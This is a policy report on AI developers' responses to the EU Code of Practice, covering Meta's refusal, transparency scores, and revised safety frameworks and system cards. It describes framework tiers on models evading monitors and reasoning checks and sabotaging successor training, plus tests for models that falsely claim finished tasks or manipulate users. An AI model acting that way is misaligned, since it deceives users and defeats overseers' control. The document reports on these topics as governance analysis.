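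The Code's text contradicts him. It describes itself as guidance for meeting existing obligations "without creating new ones", as quoted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing by the American law firm Paul, Weiss. That is legally right, since a voluntary document can't add to the Act and Meta remains free to comply in another way. But Meta's complaint has some merit, because the Code is far more detailed than Article 55. If the AI Office treats that detail as the normal meaning of the article, a developer that didn't sign will in practice have to match it or explain why its own approach is as good.

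Meta was already disclosing less before it refused to sign the code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of what developers make public, gave Meta 31 points out of 100, down from 60 in 2024. Part of the drop comes from a harder test, because the researchers had rewritten most of their indicators in between, but some of it reflects a real decline in disclosure. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of content the model should avoid, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model in 2025, and made no similar disclosure elsewhere. It had also said how many chips it used to train an earlier model, whereas for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total computing hours but not the number of chips.

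Llama 4 came out in April 2025, before Meta refused to sign the code, so the refusal cannot have caused any of this. Two companies that signed also became less open over the same period. OpenAI's score fell from 49 to 35 and Mistral AI's from 55 to 18.

Meta continued to publish safety material without signing the code. It already had its February 2025 framework, and it published safety documents for its Muse models in 2026. This matters for judging the signatories because it shows that a large developer can produce such documents for other reasons. By then, California's SB 53 also required them from large developers, whether or not they had signed the code.

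Meta has also accepted voluntary commitments elsewhere. On 29 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, companies are to have internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The safety chapter that Meta rejected contains fairly similar requirements. At a later meeting with the White House, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and to aim for a first board committee review by the end of January 2027.

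The similarity suggests that Meta did not object to oversight arrangements in general. The accord is two pages long and creates no regulatory requirements, while the Code has three chapters and is backed by a regulator that can impose fines. Meta may have objected to the Code's detail or to its supervisor. The accord also comes 14 months after the refusal and follows a series of safety incidents, so Meta's view of the Code's substance may have changed.

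### Two comparisons of signatories with other developers

Researchers have published two comparisons of signatories and non-signatories. Both measure what companies disclose, and neither was designed to test compliance with the safety chapter.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering how a company builds its main model, what it reports about the model's abilities and risks, and how it tracks the model's use. Eight had signed the Code, counting xAI: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Writer and xAI. Five had not: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens after release, such as their usage policies.

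*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of language models for German public administration from Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company. Documentation is one of its several criteria. To score it, the researchers turned the Code's transparency chapter, mainly its model documentation form, into 20 questions and added one on whether the developer had signed the Code. Each answer could earn up to two points, and the researchers looked only at developers' websites, model cards and technical papers. The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, against 26.3 for the other 21 models.

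The table shows the scores from both Wan and colleagues and MÖVE. The group averages for Wan and colleagues are calculated from the scores they published for each company. One MÖVE row excludes the question on signing, which gives every signatory's model two points.

| Measure | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues: average score out of 100 | 45.0 | 33.8 |
| Wan and colleagues: average without IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs | 32.2 | 25.8 |
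| Wan and colleagues: indicators on risks | 40% | 20% |
| Wan and colleagues: indicators on safeguards in the model | 50% | 16% |
| Wan and colleagues: indicators on how the company got its data | 30% | 32% |
| Dalerci and colleagues: average score out of 42 | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| Dalerci and colleagues: average without the question on signing | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Dalerci and colleagues: use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
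| Dalerci and colleagues: training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Dalerci and colleagues: computing and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The signatories' overall lead in MÖVE comes from the scoring. Signing itself earns two points, and signatories lead by 1.3, so they are slightly behind on the documentation. Their higher scores on use and deployment are real but, as Dalerci and colleagues note, reflect the kinds of organisations in the sample. The signatories are Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which sell access to models and need usage policies for their customers. The other group includes research laboratories and small firms that adapt other companies' models, and they have less need for such documents.

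Signatories' lead is larger in the Transparency Index, especially on the subjects closest to the safety chapter. They disclosed twice as much as non-signatories about risks and about three times as much about the safeguards trained into their models. But a few companies account for the signatories' high scores on these subjects. On risks, IBM earned every point, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60%, and Mistral AI and xAI earned none.

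### How much the comparisons can bear

The samples are too small for the averages to be stable. IBM scored 95 and Writer 72, and without them the remaining six signatories average 32, slightly below the average for the five non-signatories. AI21 Labs, with 66 points, raises the non-signatories' average in the same way. If all three companies are excluded, signatories lead by about six points. All three sell mainly to businesses, which often want documentation before they buy. MÖVE covers more models, but its 18 signatory models come from four companies, and a company's habits affect every model it makes.

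The way the researchers collected the information also favours signatories. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high, partly because they could disclose information that was not public. Five of the eight signatories wrote their own, against two of the five non-signatories. Signatories lead by about eight points among companies that wrote their own reports, and by two points, 26 to 24, among the other six. With groups of two to five companies, these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that some of the 11.2-point gap reflects companies' willingness to write their own reports.

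Open release has the opposite effect. Publishing a model's weights reveals its size and architecture, and developers that do this usually also document how to get the model and run it. Four of the five non-signatories in the index released their main model this way, while IBM was the only signatory to do so. Dalerci and colleagues think this higher share of open models probably explains why non-signatories did better on architecture, access, training data and computing. This could hide a difference in effort, because a closed developer that wrote careful documentation might still score below an open one that did little beyond publishing the weights.

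Timing is a more serious problem for measuring the Code's effect. The index scored companies on the main model they had in May 2025, and the reports date from May and June, though companies could correct them until September. Almost all of the signatories' lead therefore predates their signing. Wan and colleagues likewise judged that the Code had so far made minimal difference to how much companies disclosed. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of the experts who wrote the Code, so he had little reason to play down its influence. The researchers did see the Code influence content in one case, when Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework.

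MÖVE came out in June 2026, but many of the models it covers are older than the Code. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and the Gemma 2 models date from 2024. Developers could have updated the documentation since then, but they had little reason to hurry because the Act gives them until August 2027 to comply for models this old.

### Who chooses to sign

The signatories were already ahead before they signed, which suggests self-selection. The companies most likely to sign were probably those that had to change least. OpenAI and Anthropic both described the Code as an extension of what they were already doing. Such a company gets less paperwork and more legal certainty for little extra work. A company with little documentation would have to do much more for the same benefit, and might prefer to wait and see what the AI Office demands. The pattern was similar for the 2023 White House commitments, where the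 companies that signed first scored higher.

Self-selection by careful developers doesn't explain every signature. xAI and Mistral AI both signed the Code, although Wan and colleagues found that neither disclosed thresholds for unacceptable risk. Mistral AI scored 18 out of 42 in MÖVE, the lowest of any full signatory. The research initiative Swiss AI hasn't signed, although it designed its model Apertus 70B with the AI Act in mind and the model got the highest score in MÖVE, 38. Apertus 70B lost two of its four missing points because Swiss AI hadn't signed.

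These exceptions are more useful than the averages. The companies to watch are xAI and Mistral AI, which signed with the most left to do. The doubts about timing already described apply to xAI's August 2025 documents, and Mistral AI missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework.

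## How companies rewrote their safety frameworks, September 2025 to mid-2026

When Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025, none of their safety frameworks had a threshold for harmful manipulation, and all three decided for themselves when to involve outside testers. Each published something new over the following ten months.

| Date | Company | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
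| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | New version of its only framework |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | New document for legal duties |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Rewrite of its voluntary policy |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | New version of its only framework |
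| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | New document for legal duties |

Most of the rewriting came late. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and two companion pages, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), compared leading developers' frameworks with the Code. Each page is a table of the Code's measures with a column for each of eight companies. The institute lists a framework for five companies and none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Only two of the five frameworks, Google DeepMind's and xAI's, dated from after 2 August 2025. Meta's dated from 14 July, four days before the company refused to sign the Code.

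More than three months after the EU duties began, Anthropic and OpenAI had not changed their public safety frameworks since spring 2025. They may have sent the AI Office confidential frameworks by then.

### Google DeepMind kept a single framework

Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* seven weeks after the EU duties began, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026) changed more of the process.

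Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework adds Tracked Capability Levels below the existing Critical Capability Levels, which concern severe harm. The new levels, two so far, cover harm that would be "significant but not severe". A model reaches the first if it helps people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on that smaller scale. It reaches the second if it has enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

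When a model reaches a tracked level, Google DeepMind assesses how much risk remains after safeguards. A critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risk to an acceptable level.

With the new level, extra scrutiny for weapons starts earlier. The change for loss of control is mixed. Version 2.0 had two critical thresholds for undermining human control, while version 3.1 has one tracked level, which puts this ability in the lower class of harm. But the company also promises to periodically assess the risk from a model at that level, including from high-risk uses inside Google, such as building security infrastructure.

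Google DeepMind also raised the security level for models that reach its weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds, though its security levels are still only recommendations. It uses a scale from the research institute RAND, on which levels 1 to 5 protect against increasingly capable attackers. The new level, "2+", adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, the two groups that the Code tells signatories to plan for.

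Some of the wording is also close to the Code's. Google DeepMind will review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that events have undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. The *Code of Practice* requires the same two-part review in very similar words. One security measure in version 3.1, "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", shares its name with a heading in the Code's security appendix.

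Google DeepMind does not credit the Code for any of this. Its footnote on influences lists UK government guidance, METR, Anthropic's policy, Anthropic's page on California's SB 53, OpenAI's framework and reports from the Frontier Model Forum. The most likely explanation for the shared wording is that the drafters consulted the Code, but they also had these other documents to draw on.

Version 3.1 also falls short of the Code in several places:

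- It has no forecast of when Google expects to have a model beyond its current tier.
- Its section on governance is three sentences long. Google DeepMind says it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" but names no officer or committee.
- On sharing information with governments, the company keeps the narrow aim it had before the Code.
- The company may count what rival models already allow when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If a competitor's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

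The first three may only be gaps in what Google publishes, since the AI Office may have a fuller document. The clause on rival models is substantive. Three months after version 3.1, the AI Office told signatories that such clauses are acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, so Google's next revision will be a good test of the AI Office's influence.

### Anthropic wrote a second document for the law

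In late August 2025, Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework for catastrophic risks and mentioned no separate document for legal duties (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic published such a document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with that law.

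According to Anthropic's December summary, the framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. It has tiers for judging a model's capabilities in these areas, and it describes Anthropic's safeguards, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents. Anthropic said much of this evolved from practices it had followed for years.

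Anthropic's announcement focused on California, describing the new Frontier Compliance Framework as its means of complying with "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" without naming the EU. In February 2026 Anthropic listed the EU Code among the rules that now require developers to publish such frameworks, although the Code requires publication only in some circumstances. It said it meets these requirements through public documents that include the Frontier Compliance Framework. The Californian deadline explains the framework's publication date much better than the EU rules, which had already applied for almost five months.

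Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy became a purely voluntary document that sets out what the company thinks best practice should be. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the most severe risks and will deal with other legal requirements in separate documents. The two kinds of document also define risk differently. In the policy, "catastrophic" means something like an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems, while laws such as SB 53 set specific thresholds for harm. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law without posing one under the policy.

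### What Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy

Two months after publishing the compliance document, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy. Version 2.2 opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 does not contain this commitment.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, compared the old and new versions. They found that Anthropic had removed or weakened several things:

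- the implied promise to pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level;
- the commitment to stronger security for more capable models, at RAND's level 4, which would protect weights from theft by states and is now only a recommendation to the industry;
- the practice of specifying safeguards two levels beyond current capabilities, which now extends only one level ahead;
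- the promise of an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher;
- radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk category, along with references to cyber operations, which the old policy had only kept under assessment.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It promised to keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, and to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. It also added to its framework the risk of a model sabotaging high-stakes work, such as the training of its successors.

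Anthropic has introduced two new kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models and give the reasons for continuing to develop and release them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that tests had not clearly shown whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more capable models had come out. The second was that political interest had moved from safety towards competitiveness. The third was that a single company might find it impossible to meet the requirements at higher levels.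 Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Since its second version, the policy had contained a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, but they still count the change as a loss, because breaking a public pledge would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and perhaps brought in regulators. After criticism, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, as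 any company is.

After the February rewrite, Anthropic still has a duty to hold back a dangerous model because it remains a signatory of the Code, which bars it from proceeding with a model whose risks are unacceptable. Under its old policy, the public knew which abilities would require Anthropic to hold a model back and, for the nearer thresholds, which safeguards would allow it to proceed. The company now sets the limit of acceptable risk itself under the Code, and only the AI Office can read the full reasoning.

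### OpenAI's new document, read against the Code

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework nearly five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the Commission could enforce the EU rules. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties.

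OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the safety framework that California requires and the "publicly available summary" of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework under the Code. Calling it a summary implies that the AI Office has a fuller version.

OpenAI uses three tiers for cyber offence and for chemical and biological weapons. The upper two are the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds under new names. For example, a model reaches Tier 2 for weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, which was already the definition of High. OpenAI has added Tier 1 for models that offer little beyond what is publicly available or give experts minor help.

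The tiers for loss of control are newer and cover deception and the ability to escape monitoring as well as self-improvement. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

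The table compares OpenAI's main provisions with the Code.

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's public document |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Four compulsory risks, with measurable tiers for each | All four risks, but no tiers for manipulation |
| Oversight | Clear responsibility at every level, including a body that oversees systemic risk | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk in the EU |
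| Reasons for accepting a risk | A written justification in the Model Report, with the conditions under which it would fail | The same |
| Updates to Model Reports | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A decision every six months on whether to update, with similar exceptions |
| Lighter tests between full assessments | At set points in the model's life | "May" run them, for example when it releases an updated model |
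| Review of the framework | At least once a year, covering adequacy and adherence | At least once a year, with a remediation plan for any lapse |
| Independent external evaluation | The default, with two exceptions | "May" consult outside experts |
| Forecast of reaching a higher tier | Required | None |

OpenAI says the remediation plan applies "for the EU Code of Practice", and promises to draft and carry one out if it finds that it has not followed the Code or must do more to keep following it. The rule on updating Model Reports also clearly comes from the Code, since one of its exceptions cites a Code appendix by number. The security section borrows the headings of the Code's security appendix, such as insider threats and security assurance. Unlike the Code, OpenAI does not describe the attackers that its defences should withstand.

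Because OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, its directors also have a new formal role in overseeing systemic risk. OpenAI will present important changes to the framework to them and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent. The document does not indicate that the Irish directors can stop a release, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. The new role clarifies who answers to the regulator, but it remains unclear whether the directors have any influence over what researchers in San Francisco train.

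OpenAI's wording on outside experts is the weakest match with the Code, and it is no firmer than in the Preparedness Framework. Ten months after signing the Code, OpenAI still says only that it "may" seek their input. It may well do more in practice, but it has not publicly committed to more.

Other parts of OpenAI's legal document follow California's SB 53. OpenAI uses the law's figures to define a severe risk, which is any foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This definition covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the upper tiers for weapons and cyber offence are the same in both documents, so the broader definition has not led OpenAI to apply its strongest safeguards any earlier.

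OpenAI did not carry over the Preparedness Framework's clause on competitors' safeguards. The omission is consistent with the position the AI Office took in July 2026, but OpenAI published the document almost two months earlier. The clause may still affect decisions through the voluntary framework.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI

METR's list of published frameworks had twelve entries in March 2025. A later edition, which dates from after the EU duties began because it includes Google DeepMind's version 3.0, also has twelve. It includes Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name, and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. METR gives version numbers for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not for Microsoft or Amazon, so the list doesn't show whether either company has revised its framework since signing the Code.

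Mistral AI is not on the list, although it signed the Code and promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. Williams and Freund also counted twelve companies in early 2026. They did not name them all, but the unchanged total suggests that Mistral AI had still not published a framework.

Mistral AI may still have an unpublished framework. It could have filed a complete one with the AI Office and decided that the public did not need a summary. Or it may believe that none of its models has systemic risk, in which case the Code would not require a framework. The lack of a public framework is therefore much harder to interpret than a published one would have been.

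### Harmful manipulation in three companies' documents

Of the four compulsory risks, harmful manipulation is the one where the Code's influence on frameworks is easiest to trace, because none of these three companies had a threshold for it when the duties began.

Google DeepMind acted first, adding a manipulation threshold in version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, and credited its own research on how generative AI manipulates people. In version 3.1, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably lead to severe harm. The threshold is defined by capability, as the Code requires, but it is hard to measure. The company does not publish how large a change in beliefs counts as substantial or which situations count as high-stakes. It says the threshold is exploratory and may change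 substantially.

It also argues against expensive security for models that reach the threshold, because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

Anthropic's record is less clear. Its December 2025 announcement did not list manipulation among the risks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, but by 23 July 2026 its description of the framework included "harmful manipulation" (Anthropic, 2026). Either Anthropic added the risk in between, or the framework already covered it and the announcement left it out. The December list matches California's law, which does not treat manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so it is plausible that Anthropic added it later for the EU. In either case, Anthropic put the risk only in its legal document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy still has no threshold for it.

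OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework but sets no tiers for it. It calls its approach exploratory and says it estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three risks, although the Code requires such an estimate for all four. As it did when it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it can best address these risks by monitoring how people use its products rather than by testing models before release.

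OpenAI also describes the risk more narrowly than the Code does. It mentions distorting people's behaviour but not their beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Monitoring is a sensible defence against a campaign that uses many accounts, but it would be less likely to catch a model that misleads one minister or chief executive over a long series of private conversations. The Code's definition includes this case, which is missing from OpenAI's examples.

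The companies' caution is partly justified, because there is no agreed method for setting a threshold for manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, gives sample tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but its section on manipulation opens with a note that the developer should define a measurable tier.

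| Company | Voluntary policy | Legal document |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory threshold since September 2025 | No separate public document |
| Anthropic | No threshold | Included by July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Removed in April 2025 | Included since May 2026, without tiers |

All three companies now name the risk in public, but only one has published a threshold. The Code is very probably why OpenAI brought the subject back, since the company had voluntarily dropped it a year earlier, California did not require it, and OpenAI's definition begins with the Code's phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior". But the Code has not changed OpenAI's view of how to handle the risk. The company has published a new document but has not yet added a new test or safeguard.

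### Does the split protect a minimum or weaken the promises?

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents, one that they must give regulators and one that they can change at will. Both companies say the voluntary document is for commitments that go beyond the law. OpenAI also wants to be free to define risk in its own way and to develop its methods without waiting for legislators.

There is a good case for the arrangement. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that a law stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models become more capable or competition intensifies. It soon rewrote its own voluntary policy, which no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons or mentions cyber operations. The Frontier Compliance Framework still covers all of these risks, and under the Code Anthropic cannot simply drop them. If Anthropic had relied only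 on the voluntary policy, they might have disappeared from its public commitments.

A company may also be more candid in a voluntary policy that doesn't have to serve as proof of compliance. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund expect the new Risk Reports to make it easier for Anthropic to state that risks across the industry are too high, even when it decides to go ahead. They also note that the reports contain much the same kind of information that the Code requires companies to send to regulators. Since Anthropic publishes its reports with some redactions, outsiders can read material that under the Code alone might have gone only to the AI Office.

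The argument against the split is that a company can weaken its own promises, point to its legal document, and truthfully say that it complies with every law. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if another company has released one first. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

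Two documents are also harder to follow than one. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause on what the company will do if a competitor releases a dangerous model, but the Frontier Governance Framework does not.

There is little evidence that splitting the documents caused any weakening. Only one of the two companies that split their documents has clearly weakened its voluntary policy since, and it cited competition, ambiguous tests and the political climate, none of which depends on having a second document. Google DeepMind kept a single framework, which also lets the company take competitors' weaker safeguards into account. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's rewrite but became more positive, partly because they think it is better to admit constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not have honoured.

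The legal minimum does not cover everything that Anthropic gave up. Anthropic's old policy would have required defences against theft by states before the company could use its most capable future models. The Code's security rules are designed for attackers with far fewer resources than a state intelligence service, so a signatory can meet those rules and still be unable to keep a state from stealing its models.

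## What system cards and model reports show about testing and safeguards

System cards and model reports describe what a company did with one model, so they are better than safety frameworks for finding new tests and safeguards. Google's documents allow the clearest comparison of practice before and after the EU duties began. Its card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 built for longer reasoning, is dated 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. Its full safety report on the next major model followed in November. OpenAI's most detailed recent document is the card for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, released in September 2026.

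The table compares Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks tested | Weapons, cyber offence, automated AI research, deceptive behaviour | The same four, plus harmful manipulation | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence, AI self-improvement, unauthorised actions, evading monitors |
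| Harmful manipulation | Not among the risk areas | Study with 610 people | No test |
| Effort to draw out abilities | 50 attempts at each hard cyber task | 75 attempts at each hard cyber task, with more tools | Versions that don't refuse, scores corrected for refusals, up to 64 helper agents |
| Outside evaluators | Third parties, including on weapons | Unnamed third parties in all five areas, on an earlier version | Five named organisations and four unnamed firms |
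| Tests of safeguards | Attempts to break them | Attempts to break them, no results given | Attempts to break them, with success rates |
| Judgement of remaining risk | More study needed on weapons; released with extra safeguards | No critical threshold reached; acceptable | Critical for cyber offence, High for biology and chemistry; safeguards sufficient |
| Publication | 1 August 2025 | Month of release | Day of release, with three later rounds of changes |

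Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late in spring 2025, but the company's timing later improved.

### Google changed its yardstick along with its tests

In August 2025, Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is set below a critical capability level to give early warning. Google DeepMind could not yet tell whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it released the model with additional safeguards and promised further study.

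In November Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had not reached the alert threshold for weapons. It had improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory biology questions, and did notably better than Deep Think on the cloning section. It showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories.

The result depends partly on a change in the threshold. Deep Think's threshold concerned whether the model would substantially increase the ability of people with few resources to cause a mass-casualty event. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind asked whether the model would help people with low to medium resources in specific scenarios, and so cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company considers the new method a better match for real-world harm. After further analysis, it also concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level.

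There is a good argument for the change. Answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one, so a high quiz score is weak evidence of how many more attacks would succeed. The Code also asks companies to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, which Google's new method comes closer to doing. But outsiders, who can repeat a quiz, cannot check an estimate based on scenarios that Google keeps private. A reader comparing only the two results might wrongly conclude that the newer model knew less.

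The cyber results are easier to follow. On the 12 hardest tasks in Google's own benchmark, Deep Think solved 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google had anticipated that these tasks would become too easy and commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded from this result that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level.

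Some of the increase from 6 to 11 comes from better testing. Gemini 3 Pro had more tools, including web search, and more steps per attempt than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though fewer attempts (75 rather than 100). Google DeepMind warns that these differences prevent a strict comparison and says it prioritises measuring the newest model accurately over consistency with older ones. The Code's rules on testing would also favour this approach. But it means that a series of published scores can't separate improvements in the model from more thorough testing.

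The Gemini 3 Pro report does not mention the EU, the AI Act or the Code, but some of its language resembles theirs. Google discusses possible deficiencies in its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", and "systemic risk" is a term from the Act. Google also adds a safety margin for uncertainty and describes measures to make safeguards more robust "under adversarial pressure", a phrase that also appears in the Code. Google had to give the AI Office a Model Report on any new model with systemic risk, so the similar wording may come from writing the two documents together, but this is a guess.

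### A manipulation test at Google, none at OpenAI

The study of harmful manipulation is the clearest new test in Google's documents. Google added this risk to its framework in September 2025 and published results for one model two months later.

Google DeepMind ran two kinds of test. One measured how often Gemini 3 Pro tries to manipulate users. A chatbot played a user facing a decision, and Google DeepMind instructed Gemini 3 Pro either only to help or to persuade the user of a set position, in which case it also had a list of manipulative techniques it could use. An automated system then counted the manipulative cues. Gemini 3 Pro produced them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro under both sets of instructions.

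The other test measured whether manipulation works on people. Google recruited 610 people in the UK through the online platform Prolific. Some talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, while a control group of 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Google measured how strongly participants held their opinions before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. It compared the odds of a change in the two groups.

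The chatbots changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported that neither came near the alert threshold. Google does not explain in the report how it set that threshold.

This is a real experiment, with an ethics committee whose members and chair come from outside the company, but it covers only part of the risk in the Code. Participants knew they were in a study, and a change of opinion straight after a conversation may not last. The Code also covers people who make high-stakes decisions, and an online panel includes few of them. A study with a few hundred participants could also easily miss a small difference, so a result that is not statistically significant does not rule one out.

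Google also hired outside testers for this area. They sent about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and threats to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. Their tests measured how readily the model produces harmful content for a malicious user, not how well it persuades people.

Google's risk areas did not include manipulation on 1 August but did by November, which is consistent with an effect of the Code. However, the work may well have started before the duties did, because a study of this kind takes time to design. Google built the test on its own research from 2024, and the Code's March 2025 draft had already listed the risk. Google did not add a safeguard as a result of the test, but said it would keep monitoring the increase in manipulative cues and explore further mitigations.

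The main card for Astra contains no test of harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had listed the risk in its Frontier Governance Framework three months earlier. The card includes tests of deception, such as whether the model falsely claims to have finished a coding task or hides that its search tool is broken. These tests check whether the model is honest with the user about its own work, but an honest model could still be very persuasive. The card also has no test for radiological or nuclear weapons, which the framework covers.

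OpenAI may have assessed both risks in its Model Report to the AI Office. It also prefers to handle manipulation by monitoring how people use its products, so the absence of a test is consistent with its stated approach. In its public documents, however, the Code has led OpenAI to return manipulation to its framework but not to its system card.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A test that understates what a model can do may leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to avoid this. The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, to reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers, and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. Testers can give the model more attempts, more time to reason, better prompts, tools, or a scaffold, which is software that helps the model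 plan and correct itself. They can also test a version trained to be helpful without refusing.

The Future of Life Institute checked the documents that eight developers had published about their models against this requirement and found relevant information for three of the developers.

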